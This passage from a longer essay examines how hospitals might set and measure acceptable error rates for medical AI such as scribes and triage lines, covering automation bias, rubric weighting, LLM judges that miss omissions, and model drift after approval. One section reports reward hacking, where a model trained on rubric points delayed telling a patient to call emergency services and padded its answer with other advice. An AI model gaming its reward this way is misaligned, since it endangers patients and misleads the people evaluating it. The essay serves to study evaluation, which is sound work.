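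Which systems count as acceptable depends on the standard. A ceiling of 2% would have excluded every system, while a rule that advice must be safer than inaction would have admitted all of them. But inaction is a weak comparator, because a patient without AI normally still has a doctor. Wu and colleagues therefore also ran a randomised study with 101 practising generalist physicians, who each wrote plans for six cases. The physicians scored higher with access to GPT-5.4 than with conventional resources alone.

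These percentages don't measure how often patients were injured. The judge often scored an action as omitted when the advice only implied it, and many of the omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, which some doctors may not expect from a specialist's reply. Both would make the systems look worse. The severity rule would make them look better, because an error counted as severe only if all three physicians rated it so, and a single dissent moved it down a grade.

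To combine errors into one score, Wu and colleagues gave mild, moderate and severe harm weights of 1, 8 and 24. They chose these from a range where small changes to the weights barely altered the ranking of the models. This is a good reason to trust the ranking, but it does not show that one severe error is as bad as three moderate ones. A hospital that uses the score to decide whether a system is safe enough has accepted that equivalence, probably without noticing.

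### When a professional checks every output

A hospital may think it can tolerate a fairly high error rate because a doctor reads every output before acting on it. Dratsch and colleagues tested this kind of safeguard in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023). Radiologists of varying experience graded mammograms on a standard scale while a computer suggested grades, some of which the researchers had deliberately made wrong.

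When the suggestions were correct, the readers were right about 80% of the time. With wrong suggestions, accuracy fell to 19.8% among inexperienced readers, 24.8% among moderately experienced ones and 45.5% among the very experienced, according to *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*. So even the best readers lost nearly half their accuracy, with the whole image in front of them. (Correct suggestions may have helped the readers, so the fall from what they would have managed alone was probably smaller.)

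Experience may offer more protection than this. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without AI. Where the AI had marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 63.3% of readings without AI and only 23.3% with it. Very experienced readers did so in 63.3% of readings with and without AI. But each of these figures comes from just 30 readings, and a false mark gives the reader something to look at, whereas a doctor checking a scribe's draft for a missing allergy has to notice an omission.

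Human checking may still be useful despite this evidence. In the MASAI trial, radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 with standard reading. A team can do better overall even if its members follow some wrong suggestions, as long as wrong suggestions are rare enough. Professionals also fail to follow good suggestions. In the randomised study by Wu and colleagues, physicians often left out appropriate recommendations that GPT-5.4 had given them, and even with AI assistance they scored below many AI systems working alone.

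These experiments rule out writing "a clinician reviews every note" in a safety document and treating the errors as caught. Suppose a scribe makes ten serious errors in 1,000 drafts. If doctors catch 95% of them, one error reaches the record in every 2,000 notes; if they catch 45%, eleven do. A hospital could find out which figure is closer to the truth by planting known errors in practice drafts and counting how many its doctors correct. The studies above concern images, so their percentages should not be used for notes.

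### Should experts set the limits?

The obvious people to decide how much failure to accept are those who know the work. The argument for this goes roughly as follows:

1. To set a limit on a failure, one has to know how likely it is to cause harm and how serious that harm would be.
2. Experts in the field know this better than anyone else.
3. The people who know most about what a limit depends on should set it.
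4. Therefore, experts should set the limits.

Premise 2 is hard to dispute. One case in NOHARM concerns a 68-year-old woman with metastatic melanoma who had a severe reaction to an immunotherapy infusion and wants to continue the treatment. Gemini 2.5 Pro suggested a slower infusion with protective drugs. GPT-5.5 advised cancelling the next dose and referring her urgently to an allergist. Both answers sound careful, and it takes an expert to know that Gemini's is dangerous because the guidance is to stop the drug after a reaction this severe.

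Experts are also answerable for their decisions in a way that a panel of volunteers isn't. In England, the clinical safety officer who signs off health software must currently be a registered health or care professional, and so could lose that registration.

Premise 1 omits that a limit also depends on how much of one harm people should accept to avoid another, which medical training doesn't teach. An emergency physician knows what usually happens to someone whose heart attack goes unnoticed. She has no special knowledge of whether 245 other people should each spend a night in a waiting room to keep one heart attack from being missed, and she won't be one of the 245. The woman with melanoma knows less than her doctors about the risk of a second reaction, but she is the one who may have few other treatments left.

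Doctors make such trade-offs every day, under a duty to their patients, and they see the results firsthand. That makes them better judges than a vendor or a finance office. But whoever sets a threshold for thousands of callers can't ask each of them what they want, as a doctor can with a patient at the bedside, so they need some other way of finding out.

Experts also disagree with one another. Abou Mrad and colleagues cite a case in which three urologists disagreed about which of an AI auditor's warnings were meaningful. Apparent agreement can hide differences too. The NOHARM physicians counted as agreeing on an action if their ratings fell within a three-point range, so they could agree with ratings of 7, 8 and 9, which stood for mild, moderate and severe harm. Patients would disagree as well, so this is less of an objection to relying on experts than it seems. Whoever sits on the panel,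 disagreement is a reason to publish the range of opinion and say who made the final choice.

The most uncomfortable objection to letting experts decide which failures are acceptable is that they may protect their profession. Radiologists, for example, have a stake in how safe a system must be before it can replace them. UK rules currently require a human to sign off each X-ray report, which makes fully autonomous reporting illegal. Yet Nash and colleagues, several of whom work in radiology departments, propose working out the safety thresholds that would justify changing those rules, so experts don't always put their profession first. Self-interest can also make experts more lenient. The British general practitioners who called most of their AI scribes' errors minor were judging a tool that saves them paperwork, and the errors were in other people's records. Making experts declare what they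 stand to gain, and giving people outside the affected profession a vote, would be better than excluding experts, since nobody else can tell which errors are dangerous.

Patients and the public currently have a few ways to influence these decisions, most of them limited. NHS England's review began with 11 focus groups of manufacturers, care providers, safety officers and industry experts; its summary doesn't list patients among them. The public consultation that followed was open to patients and asked how far the public should be "informed or engaged" in keeping these technologies safe, but NHS England described it as primarily a technical exercise for people who already knew the standards. The FDA also invited comments on its discussion paper. Data protection law gives individuals a right to opt out of some fully automated decisions, which Nash and colleagues expect would cover autonomous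 X-ray reports. Opting out lets a patient avoid a system but gives her no say in how often it may fail. Nash and colleagues also propose a standing group in which patients would sit with radiologists, regulators and companies.

The service could ask people about the trade-off itself. A caller who doesn't yet know what is wrong with her faces the same odds as everyone else on the triage line. Compared with setting A, setting B gives her about a one in 1,250 chance of being spared a missed emergency, and about a one in five chance of an unnecessary hospital trip she wouldn't otherwise have made. Most adults can think about that choice if an expert first explains what the trip involves and what tends to happen when an emergency is missed. The service's managers would still have to make the decision and take responsibility for it, but they would know what the people affected by the failures preferred.

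## Turning expert judgement into a repeatable test

A limit of one missing allergy per 1,000 notes works only if reviewers count missing allergies the same way every time. Doctors notice different things on different days, and no hospital can pay them to read every note twice. To make their judgement repeatable, a team asks experts to write criteria and then grade a set of cases independently. The team decides how to handle disagreements, then uses the resulting reference labels to set up an automated judge, a language model that grades the remaining cases. Teachers could do the same for an AI tutor's hints, and welfare advisers for a benefits assistant's answers.

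### Writing the criteria

OpenAI's HealthBench, released in 2025, shows how much work the first step can take. *ClinConsensus* (2026), which introduces a similar Chinese benchmark, reports that 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for HealthBench's 5,000 conversations, with a median of 11 per conversation. The criteria cover accuracy, completeness, communication, use of context and following instructions, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*. Each conversation has its own criteria because a complete answer about a headache has little in common with one about a rash. In Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*, Nigam Shah, chief data scientist at Stanford Health Care, called this "a very good way to do such evaluations".

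Someone also has to decide how much each criterion counts. Here is an invented rubric for a scribe's note after a visit about chest pain:

| Criterion | Points |
|---|---:|
| Records the advice to seek emergency care if the pain returns | 10 |
| Records the new medicine and its dose | 8 |
| Records what brought the pain on and how long it lasted | 5 |
| Records the family history of heart disease | 4 |
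| Uses the clinic's headings | 3 |

A draft that leaves out only the emergency advice scores 20 out of 30. A draft that has the advice and the medicine but nothing else scores 18, so the more dangerous draft gets the higher score. Raising the advice to 15 points would reverse this result, but adding more small items to the rubric would bring the problem back. Making the advice compulsory is safer, because a draft without it would then fail whatever else it contains.

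*GAPS* (2025), which presents another rival benchmark, criticises HealthBench because people chose its weights without a transparent rationale and because its criteria have no formal link to the medical evidence. GAPS instead generates its criteria automatically from clinical guidelines. This makes them easier to trace, but guidelines offer little basis for judging whether a frightened patient will understand the answer. HealthBench Consensus, a smaller version of HealthBench, partly addresses the worry about individual judgement. It keeps only 34 important criteria that several physicians validated, according to *A rubric-based controlled comparison of frontier language models* (2026).

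In April 2026 OpenAI added HealthBench Professional, a benchmark that covers consultations, documentation and medical research (Becker's Physician Leadership, *OpenAI claims new ChatGPT model outperforms physicians on clinical tasks*). OpenAI reduced 15,079 conversations with clinicians to 525 cases. Physicians' answers scored 43.7% and OpenAI's own ChatGPT for Clinicians scored 59.0%, according to *MDIA* (2026), which warns of a conflict of interest when a company that sells models also issues the benchmark. *InclusionMed* (2026) uses a length-adjusted version of the score because an answer's length can influence an automated grade.

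The physicians' low score is a reason not to treat these percentages as pass marks. Doctors who list everything a good answer could contain will list more than most doctors would include in an answer. A hospital that required 80% would be holding the software to a standard its own staff probably don't meet. That may be sensible, but the hospital should be aware of it.

### Grading alone, then comparing

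Abou Mrad and colleagues recommend that several clinicians apply the rubric to the same cases without seeing one another's ratings or the judge's score. The mammography experiment in the previous section gives a good reason to hide the score, because readers in that experiment often followed wrong suggestions.

Simple percentages exaggerate how well graders agree. If two doctors each call 10% of notes faulty at random, they will still agree on 82% of them, because both will call 81% sound and 1% faulty. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

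κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

The two random doctors have a kappa of 0. Perfect agreement gives 1.

In an audit of 124 consultations by Misrai and colleagues, three urologists judged which of an AI auditor's flags were meaningful. They applied the same guidelines to the same transcripts, but according to Abou Mrad and colleagues they reached only "slight to fair" agreement, which on the usual scale means a kappa of up to about 0.4. The auditor's measured accuracy therefore depended on which urologist supplied the reference labels. To use invented figures, if one urologist accepted 60 of 100 flags and another accepted 30, the same auditor would be rated 60% or 30% accurate.

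Some disagreements have a right answer. If two doctors disagree about whether a note contains the advice about returning chest pain, one of them has misread it, and a third can settle the matter by adjudication. *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025) used this method to label errors in notes. Two doctors reviewed each sentence, and a senior clinician with more than 20 years' experience resolved their disagreements.

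Doctors can also have good reasons to disagree, for example about whether a note is complete enough. Abou Mrad and colleagues recommend keeping the original ratings in such cases and showing where the judge falls within their range. Forcing a single label would present the senior clinician's preference as fact. I expect many disagreements to mix the two types. Two urologists may agree that a note omits a side effect but disagree about whether it matters. Separate criteria for whether something is missing and how serious the omission is would let a team settle the first question and keep the differing ratings on the second.

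Notes that doctors have already written can be too incomplete to serve as an answer key in place of grading. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, checked 98 clinician-written notes from two public collections against transcripts of the same consultations. Every note had at least one material discrepancy. One collection averaged 10.7 per note, most of them missing facts, and the other averaged 7.1. A more lenient reviewer would have counted fewer, but an AI scribe that recorded one of those missing facts could still lose marks for disagreeing with the doctor's note.

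### Setting up a judge, and what agreement can hide

Clinicians cannot read everything these systems write. Abou Mrad and colleagues report that one vendor's system drafts notes for more than a million encounters a week. If a doctor needed five minutes to compare each note with its transcript, checking them all would take more than 2,000 doctors working full time. Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues see automated judges as a way round this bottleneck, with teams still validating the judges against human labels.

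Some automated checks also come close to clinicians. *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Chung and colleagues in which an AI checker compared statements in hospital summaries against the patient's record. Its best version agreed with clinicians on 93.2% of the statements. *A rubric-based controlled comparison of frontier language models* reports that in MedHELM, a Stanford benchmark, ratings from a jury of models had a correlation of 0.47 with clinicians' ratings, slightly above the 0.43 between clinicians. The jury was about as good a substitute for a clinician as another clinician would be, but neither correlation is high.

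To calibrate a judge, a team runs it on some of the labelled cases and looks at its mistakes. The team may then rewrite the instructions, add worked examples or move the score at which a note fails. Next it freezes the whole configuration, including the version of the underlying model, and tests the judge on labelled cases it didn't use for the adjustments. The judge can still change later, so the team also needs an anchor set of fixed cases to re-score. Many teams do much less. Abou Mrad and colleagues cite a review of 49 healthcare studies that used judges. Thirteen had no validation by human experts, and the rest used a median of three experts.

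When faults are rare, a judge that flags nothing can still agree with doctors most of the time, as the earlier scribe-checker example showed. Abou Mrad and colleagues give an example of 100 notes, five of which doctors consider unsafe. Judge A passes every note, while Judge B catches all five unsafe notes but wrongly flags five safe ones, so each agrees with the doctors on 95 notes.

| | Judge A | Judge B |
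|---|---:|---:|
| Unsafe notes caught | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Safe notes wrongly flagged | 0 of 95 | 5 of 95 |
| Agreement with doctors | 95% | 95% |
| Sensitivity | 0% | 100% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0 | 0.64 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.95 | 0.94 |

The two judges differ on kappa, because a judge that passes everything would be expected to agree on 95 notes by chance. On Gwet's AC1, another statistic that corrects for chance, judge A scores slightly higher than judge B. A hospital should therefore ask a vendor for the counts behind any agreement figure, especially the number of unsafe notes in the test. With only five unsafe notes, the 95% interval for judge B's sensitivity runs from about 57% to 100%.

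Gershon and colleagues (2026) tested judges on a decision-support system for children's medicine. The judges agreed with physicians when they rated safety on a graded scale. But when asked for a pass or fail, they passed between 89% and 100% of the answers that physicians had rated unsafe, as Abou Mrad and colleagues report. A hospital that saw only the agreement on the graded scale might have used these judges to block unsafe answers, and they would have blocked few of them.

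In the same evaluation, panels of several model judges agreed with physicians no more closely than the best single judge did. The judges also agreed with one another more than with the physicians, so a unanimous verdict from three models may mean only that all three made the same mistake.

HealthBench's grader needs the same scrutiny. According to The Decoder, OpenAI found that GPT-4.1, which does the grading, agreed with doctors about as well as doctors agree with each other. That is encouraging for comparing models across thousands of criteria, but it doesn't by itself show how often the grader misses a dangerous answer.

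### One note in three, or nearly all of them

The wording of a judge's instructions can matter more than the quality of the notes it reads. The clearest evidence comes from *One note in three*, for which Fox and colleagues ran the same 142 consultations through three commercial scribes. The consultations comprised 57 recordings of British doctors with actors as patients, 45 simulated American visits, and 40 that the team wrote. One scribe produced each note in two formats, for a total of 565 notes.

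Claude Opus 5 then searched every note 12 times, 11 times for a known type of failure and once for anything else. It proposed 13,678 possible errors and rated 5,898 of them important enough to pursue. Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 each read the transcript and the note and tried to refute each of these, and a third model decided when they disagreed. This left 618 verified findings, some of them duplicates, in 177 notes, or 31.3% of the notes (interval 27.0% to 35.6%).

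The largest group concerned allergies and medicines. In a consultation about chest pain, the patient's answer to the allergy question was inaudible, but the note recorded an aspirin allergy, which could lead doctors to withhold aspirin from someone having a heart attack. Another note recorded half the paracetamol dose the doctor had specified. Two of the three scribes added physical examinations to notes of telephone calls. When a patient's name was inaudible, one scribe recorded it as Gemzar, a brand of chemotherapy.

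None of the scribes had access to patient records, which in many hospitals would have supplied names and dates. Excluding invented identities and dates, the rate falls to 24.8%. The rates for the three products ranged from 21.3% to 42.3%, but Fox and colleagues decline to rank them, partly because one product received transcripts and the other two listened to audio. The study also has no notes written by doctors from the same consultations, so it can't show whether the scribes are worse than the people they replace.

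Fox and colleagues then tested their own method by rerunning the same model, Opus 5, on 115 of the notes, with 1,295 candidate errors. They kept the evidence and settings the same and changed only the instruction. The original instruction told the model to refute a candidate if refuting it was at all defensible. The new one told it to keep a candidate if a reasonable reviewer would want it corrected before the note entered the record.

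| Reviewer and instruction | Candidate errors confirmed | Notes with at least one |
|---|---:|---:|
| Opus 5, strict | 9.3% | 27.8% |
| GPT-5.5, strict | 17.8% | 54.8% |
| Both models with a third for ties, strict | 10.3% | 27.8% |
| Opus 5, lenient towards candidates | 79.0% | 96.5% |

The same scribes fail on about a quarter of their notes or on nearly all of them, depending on one paragraph of instructions. Changing the model while keeping the strict instruction doubled the share of notes with an error, but using the more elaborate panel barely changed the count.

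Doctors couldn't establish which standard was right. A physician on the team upheld 20 of 21 verified findings in a blind check, and an independent clinician upheld 12 of 12. But the two also accepted as genuine all 13 rejected candidates mixed in with the verified findings. Their standard may have been closer to the lenient one, or clinicians may tend to accept any error they are shown. Fox and colleagues also cite a study by Bergman and colleagues in which ten clinicians judged whether flagged errors were real. The clinicians' agreement was only fair (AC1 = 0.24).

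An acceptable failure rate is therefore incomplete without instructions for counting failures. On this sample, a hospital that accepts errors in at most 30% of notes would approve these scribes under the strict panel's count and reject them under the lenient panel's. This already matters in England. Fox and colleagues point out that official guidance there requires organisations that adopt a scribe to obtain the supplier's error rate but sets no standard for producing it. A supplier can meet the requirement by truthfully reporting a low figure from a forgiving reviewer.

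*One note in three* has four authors, all of whom work at Composo, a company that sells tools for evaluating AI. The study had no external funding. Composo benefits if hospitals conclude that scribes need more evaluation. The study didn't use Composo's commercial products for the measurement, and the company has released the prompts and the findings. It hasn't named the scribes or released their notes, so outsiders can't check the figures for each scribe.

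### Per sentence or per note

Asgari and colleagues report rates that sound far lower. Fifty doctors reviewed 450 notes from 18 experiments, each covering 25 consultations, that used different prompts and methods. They found hallucinations (unsupported statements) in 1.47% of sentences and omissions in 3.45%.

These percentages have different denominators. Hallucinations appear in the notes, so the 1.47% is 191 of 12,999 note sentences. Reviewers had to look for omissions in the transcripts, so the 3.45% is 1,712 of 49,590 transcript sentences. The omission rate is a little more than twice the hallucination rate, but there were nine times as many omissions, or 3.8 per note against 0.4. The transcripts also include greetings and small talk that no note should contain, which lowers the omission rate further. The doctors classed 44% of hallucinations as major, meaning that they could change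 the patient's diagnosis or treatment, against 17% of omissions. But because there were so many omissions, major omissions still outnumbered major hallucinations by 286 to 84.

Neither percentage can be compared directly with the 31.3% of notes in Fox and colleagues' study. Notes in the Asgari study averaged about 29 sentences. If each sentence had an independent 1.47% chance of containing a hallucination, about 35% of notes would contain at least one:

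1 − (1 − 0.0147)²⁹ ≈ 0.35

Errors probably cluster in difficult consultations, so the true share is likely to be lower. Still, the calculation shows that "1.5% of sentences" and "a third of notes" could describe the same set of notes. A doctor who has to sign the note needs the second figure, even though a vendor will prefer the first.

The Asgari figures are also averages over 18 set-ups, some of which failed badly, rather than the error rate of any one product. In one set-up, GPT-4 listed the facts in the transcript before writing the note, and it made 25 major hallucinations in 25 notes, compared with 4 under a simpler prompt. One of the best set-ups had no major omissions. An earlier version of the study, *A Framework to Assess Clinical Safety and Hallucination Rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2024), lists its lead authors as affiliated with Tortus AI, a London company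 that makes a scribe. They therefore had a commercial interest in low error rates, while Composo has an interest in high ones.

Differences in method probably explain much of the confusion in this field. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a checklist for reporting studies of medical summaries written by language models, notes that published hallucination rates for these summaries range from 1.47% to 61.6%. A buyer who compares two vendors' rates without checking what each vendor counted, and what total it divided by, will learn very little about their products.

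### Judges miss what isn't there

In the study of omissions, Fox and colleagues began with notes they had checked and corrected. They made 293 flawed copies by removing a fact and 202 by adding or altering one. A judge then scored each corrected note and its flawed copy against the transcript. The researchers measured how often the judge gave the flawed copy the lower score, counting ties as half, so guessing would score 0.50.

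The study tested eight designs for the judge. Some checked only whether the note was faithful to the transcript, while others also checked whether it was complete. Some gave a verdict and others a score. Some judged once and others eight times. On added or altered facts, the eight designs scored between 0.79 and 0.94. On missing facts, they scored between 0.50, which is equivalent to guessing, and 0.63, which is not much better.

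Even these figures overstate how well the judges would perform in a hospital, which has only the note and no perfect copy to compare it with. When judges saw one note at a time, the designs that gave a verdict on completeness flagged 40% to 42% of the notes with a missing fact, but they also flagged 32% of the notes with nothing missing. Telling the judge to look for omissions mostly made it more likely to flag any note, whether or not a fact was missing.

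Fox and colleagues think the reason is that an omission leaves no text for the model to examine. A false statement can be compared with the transcript, but the question "is anything missing?" doesn't direct the model to any particular sentence. They therefore had the judge first list the facts established in the transcript, then check whether each one appeared in the note. One version did this in separate steps and caught 24.6% of the notes with an omission, while wrongly flagging 2.7% of the complete ones. Another did everything in a single request and caught 36.9%, while wrongly flagging 6.2%, and it cost much less. But the version with separate steps names the missing fact, so a doctor knows what to look for.

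Both versions still missed well over half of the faulty notes. They did especially badly when the missing fact appeared elsewhere in the note. For example, if a scribe drops an abnormal heart sound from the examination section but the diagnosis still refers to it, the judge finds the reference and passes the note. A doctor who reads only the examination section won't learn that anyone heard the sound. About a third of the facts in the original notes appeared in more than one place, so this isn't rare.

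Results may be somewhat better elsewhere, for two reasons. The eight designs ran on a model that wasn't allowed to reason at length, which keeps costs down, and a judge from Google's Gemini family caught about a fifth of omissions with false alarms below 4%. But that judge, too, was much better at spotting additions than omissions. In a study of draft messages to patients that Fox and colleagues cite, physicians caught only a quarter to a third of planted errors, but they caught omissions about as often as false statements. Human reviewers may therefore be most useful for catching the omissions that judges overlook.

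A hospital can test its own judge in much the same way. It can remove known facts from notes that doctors have checked, mix these with complete notes, and count how many of the missing facts the judge detects. The hospital should report that result separately, because a judge could be excellent at detecting invented facts but miss almost all omissions, and a single accuracy figure could hide this. The hospital will also need to set its own threshold for flagging a note, because none of the thresholds from the benchmark carried over when Fox and colleagues ran their judges on real notes from the commercial scribes.

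### When the score picks the next version

The kinds of error a judge tends to miss do more harm once its scores decide which version of a system people use. Suppose a vendor is choosing between two prompts for its scribe (all figures are hypothetical). In 100 notes, prompt A produces four invented findings and four omissions. Prompt B produces shorter notes, with two invented findings and ten omissions. The vendor's judge catches 90% of invented findings and 10% of omissions.

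| Per 100 notes | Prompt A | Prompt B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Invented findings | 4 | 2 |
| Omissions | 4 | 10 |
| All errors | 8 | 12 |
| Errors the judge sees | 4.0 | 2.8 |

The vendor picks prompt B and reports that errors have fallen by 30%, when they have risen by 50%. This happens even though nobody has cheated and the judge hasn't changed. Abou Mrad and colleagues argue that a judge used this way has become part of the intervention it was supposed to measure. This is true whether software makes the choice or a manager looks at the scores and keeps the higher one. Such choices can depend heavily on who does the judging. In one study they cite, replacing an expert panel with a single judge changed the preferred text in 41.7% of comparisons.

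The risk grows when developers use a judge's scores to train the model, because training gives the model many chances to find answers that score well without being good. Researchers call this reward hacking. Abou Mrad and colleagues describe two studies of it in medicine. In one, judges with a rubric preferred the trained model, while judges without one rated its answers lower for factual correctness.

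The second study, by Liu and colleagues, used a reward that added up points for separate items, like the chest pain rubric above. The model learned to delay the decisive instruction, such as calling emergency services, and recover the points by adding other advice. Its answers were less appropriate than the untrained model's on criteria from physicians that the training hadn't used. Neither study measured harm to patients, and both are preprints.

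Changing only the instructions can have a similar effect. In another preprint that Abou Mrad and colleagues cite, a new prompt reduced unsafe overconfidence by 24.7 percentage points according to one judge, but only 13.1 points according to a judge from a different model family. The prompt also reduced correct diagnoses by 2 to 58 points, depending on the model. A team that looked only at the first judge's safety score would have missed both the smaller estimate and the loss of correct diagnoses.

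Developers need not stop training on rubrics. *A rubric-based controlled comparison of frontier language models* cites work by Gunjal and colleagues in which rubric rewards brought substantial gains on HealthBench compared with simpler ratings. A higher rubric score after training on rubrics is weak evidence of better answers, but Abou Mrad and colleagues also found two reports in which blinded clinicians gave favourable ratings to clinical models trained on a judge's scores. Such training can evidently produce better answers as well as answers that only score higher. Evaluators can tell the two apart only by using a method that played no part in the training.

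Abou Mrad and colleagues propose comparing the new version directly with the one it would replace, on sealed cases that nobody used during development. The assessors should not have helped build the judge or choose the new version. They shouldn't know which system wrote each answer or how the judge rated it, and the team should set the criteria for success before they start. For a broad, high-risk change that would be hard to reverse, Abou Mrad and colleagues also recommend a prospective clinical study.

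Sealed cases lose their value if a team keeps returning to them. Suppose a team tests 20 prompts on the same 100 cases, and each prompt has a true success rate of 80%. If the prompts' errors are independent, the best prompt will score about 87% on average, purely by chance. A team that keeps that prompt will report a seven-point improvement that doesn't exist. On fresh cases, the prompt would score about 80%.

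These proposals would take a lot of doctors' time, and Abou Mrad and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet tested whether they are feasible or beneficial. One of the researchers co-founded a company that develops infrastructure for clinical AI, so he may have a commercial interest in stricter testing. A hospital that buys its scribe usually can't see how the vendor trained it, but it can ask where the training labels came from and whether a judge chose the current version. It can also keep a few hundred labelled cases of its own that the vendor never sees. Doctors will have to replace some of these cases whenever the results lead the vendor to change the product.

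## What changes after a system has been approved

A hospital with its own labelled cases can repeat its test at any time, but some problems will never show up in the old cases. Six things can change after an approval:

| What changes | Example | Would the old test cases reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| The model | A vendor moves its scribe to a newer model | Yes, if they cover the behaviour that changed |
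| The instructions or retrieved documents | A page that the benefits assistant relied on disappears | Yes, if the team tests the whole system and not only the model |
| The people served | A clinic starts seeing many patients who need an interpreter | No, because the cases describe the earlier patients |
| The correct answer | A new guideline lowers a recommended dose | No, because the old labels reward the outdated dose |
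| How staff use the system | Doctors stop reading drafts closely | No, because the drafts are the same as before |
| The judge | The model that grades the notes receives an update | Only if the team kept old outputs and grades them again |

### Changes inside the product

A model can change while its name stays the same. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examines what nine companies that sell access to their models tell the public about changes to them. All nine offer dated or numbered versions, but software can often call a general name instead, and the company decides which version that name refers to at any given time. DeepSeek's general name "deepseek-chat" covered ten releases in nineteen months. An AI scribe built on that name would have switched models repeatedly without its vendor changing anything.

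None of the nine companies gives outsiders a way to confirm that the model version they are using is the one covered by its published safety tests. This finding rests on one person's scoring, though a co-author audited the evidence. Such a check is technically possible. Replicate, which hosts other developers' models, labels each version with a code computed from its contents, so a tester can later check that nothing has changed.

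Old test cases can reveal a new model's faults, but someone has to look beyond the overall correctness score, which can hide them. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) describes a small manual trial of several Claude versions on programming tasks. One version wrote in the wrong programming language, and others added explanations when the instructions asked for code only. A scribe might make a similar mistake by writing a note in which every statement is true but the allergies appear under the wrong heading.

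*RADE* (2026), a framework for deploying language models safely, includes a simple measure for comparing two versions on saved cases:

D = cases in which the type of outcome changed ÷ all cases

The type of outcome might be answering, declining or referring the user to a person. If 15 of 500 saved questions to a benefits assistant get a different type of outcome after an update, D is 3%, and someone should read those 15 to see whether each change is an improvement. But D stays at zero if both versions answer and the new one gives the wrong savings limit, so the team also has to grade the content. *RADE* also recommends testing new cases with every update, since the saved ones cover only situations someone thought to include.

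*Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) points out that changes to instructions and documents are easy to overlook because the product's own code stays the same. A hospital that asks its vendor for a list of software releases may get an empty list for a month in which the scribe's behaviour changed. Patterson, South and colleagues (2026), in *Do It Right! A Methodology for Successful NLP System Development*, warn that small changes in the wording of instructions can substantially shift how accurately a model extracts facts from medical records, so a test result applies only to the exact instructions used. It may also apply only to the service through which the vendor buys the model. Abraham and Bucknall found that, by default, Microsoft's Azure service runs OpenAI models with a content filter that OpenAI's own service doesn't apply.

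### Changes around the product

Guan, Bates and Zhou (2025), in *Keeping Medical AI Healthy*, set out the standard terms for changes in the cases themselves. Let X be what a system receives and Y the correct answer. In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, P(X), changes but the right answer to any given input, P(Y | X), doesn't, as when a system tested on elderly patients starts serving young ones. In label shift, some answers become more common, as when a disease spreads. In concept shift, P(Y | X) changes, so the same patient needs a different answer, which can happen overnight when a guideline is revised.

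When concept shift changes the right answers to some questions, a test with the old labels marks correct answers as wrong. Suppose a hospital has 300 labelled questions and a new guideline changes the right answer to 12 of them. A system that follows the new guideline loses four percentage points on the old labels, while one that keeps giving the old answers scores the same as before. Changes in benefit rules cause the same problem, though often on a date known in advance.

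Testing a system's output does not detect changes in how staff work. Kellogg and colleagues warn that people may come to rely on a model too much and lose skills they would need if the hospital had to switch it off. They also expect some employees to create private uses with their own instructions and not report them, which would mean those employees are using a different system from the one the hospital approved.

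The judge may change too, even when the team has chosen a dated version to prevent this. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) studied AI agents that adapt to a judge's verdicts. With a dated version of GPT-4o as the judge, a measure of the link between the agents and the judge averaged 1.18 over eight runs in May 2026. In June, the same procedure gave exactly zero in all eight runs. According to the paper, a silent update is the only plausible explanation, because checks showed that the procedure and the model's name were the same. But a fault in the software that reads the judge's replies could also produce these zeros, and this is a single case. A team that re-runs its whole test after such a change can't tell whether the system or the judge has changed unless it also re-scores its anchor set.

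### Do language models wear out?

Hospitals have long used prediction models, which estimate things like a patient's risk of sepsis from test results. Kellogg and colleagues argue that language models don't share their main weakness. A developer trains a sepsis model for one task on records from particular hospitals and years, and the model fits those records a little too closely (overfitting). Its performance falls as patients and outcomes become less like those in the records. A general language model isn't trained for one task at one hospital, such as writing up consultations. Most clinical work is probably outside its training data already, yet it performs adequately. Because it was never fitted to one hospital's patients, a change in those patients can't make that fit worse. Kellogg and colleagues conclude that inevitable decline "cannot be assumed".

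The evidence on prediction models mostly supports the first half of this argument. Guan and colleagues describe a study of four models that predicted deaths in hospital, using 1.83 million discharge records from Maryland. The models stayed effective for more than a year and then slowly declined. Another study followed seven models of acute kidney injury for nine years. They continued to rank patients by risk about as well as before, but their predicted probabilities drifted away from actual outcomes. A doctor using the models to decide which of two patients to see first would not have noticed the drift, but one who treated everyone above a 20% risk could have been treating the wrong number of people. Whether such models "will always degrade", as Kellogg and colleagues claim, therefore depends on what one measures and for how long.

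The second half of the argument removes only one reason to expect decline. A model without a home population can still serve some people worse than others. Suppose a scribe omits an important fact from 2% of notes when the patient speaks directly to the doctor and from 8% when an interpreter is present. If interpreted visits rise from 10% to 40% of the total, the overall rate rises from 2.6% to 4.4%, even though the rate for each kind of visit stays the same. Kellogg and colleagues do expect language models to behave differently across populations, in ways that are hard to predict. Their argument is also weaker for a product whose vendor has trained the model further on one kind of clinical note, because that training gives the model a home population again.

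Language models can also get worse when their inputs haven't changed. Patterson and colleagues call it "model version drift" when a provider updates or replaces the model behind a working system. Medical knowledge can also change while a model stays the same. Guan and colleagues cite a study that gave GPT-4 the same radiology exam questions twice, several months apart. It chose a different answer 25.5% of the time. GPT-4 has since been superseded, a different answer isn't necessarily a worse one, and some answers might have changed even if the test had been repeated immediately. But because the questions were identical, a change in patients can't explain the result.

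Kellogg and colleagues accept most of this. They list outdated knowledge, changed prompts and new surroundings among the causes of poor performance, and note that hospitals may not know when a vendor has updated a model. They propose monitoring for different problems, partly by pooling warning signs from every task that uses the same ability, such as summarising, but this is not a reason to monitor less. A prediction model that no one changes tends to decline gradually, so a yearly check may catch the problem in time. But a language model can perform steadily for ten months and then change overnight, so a yearly check could come months too late.

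### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

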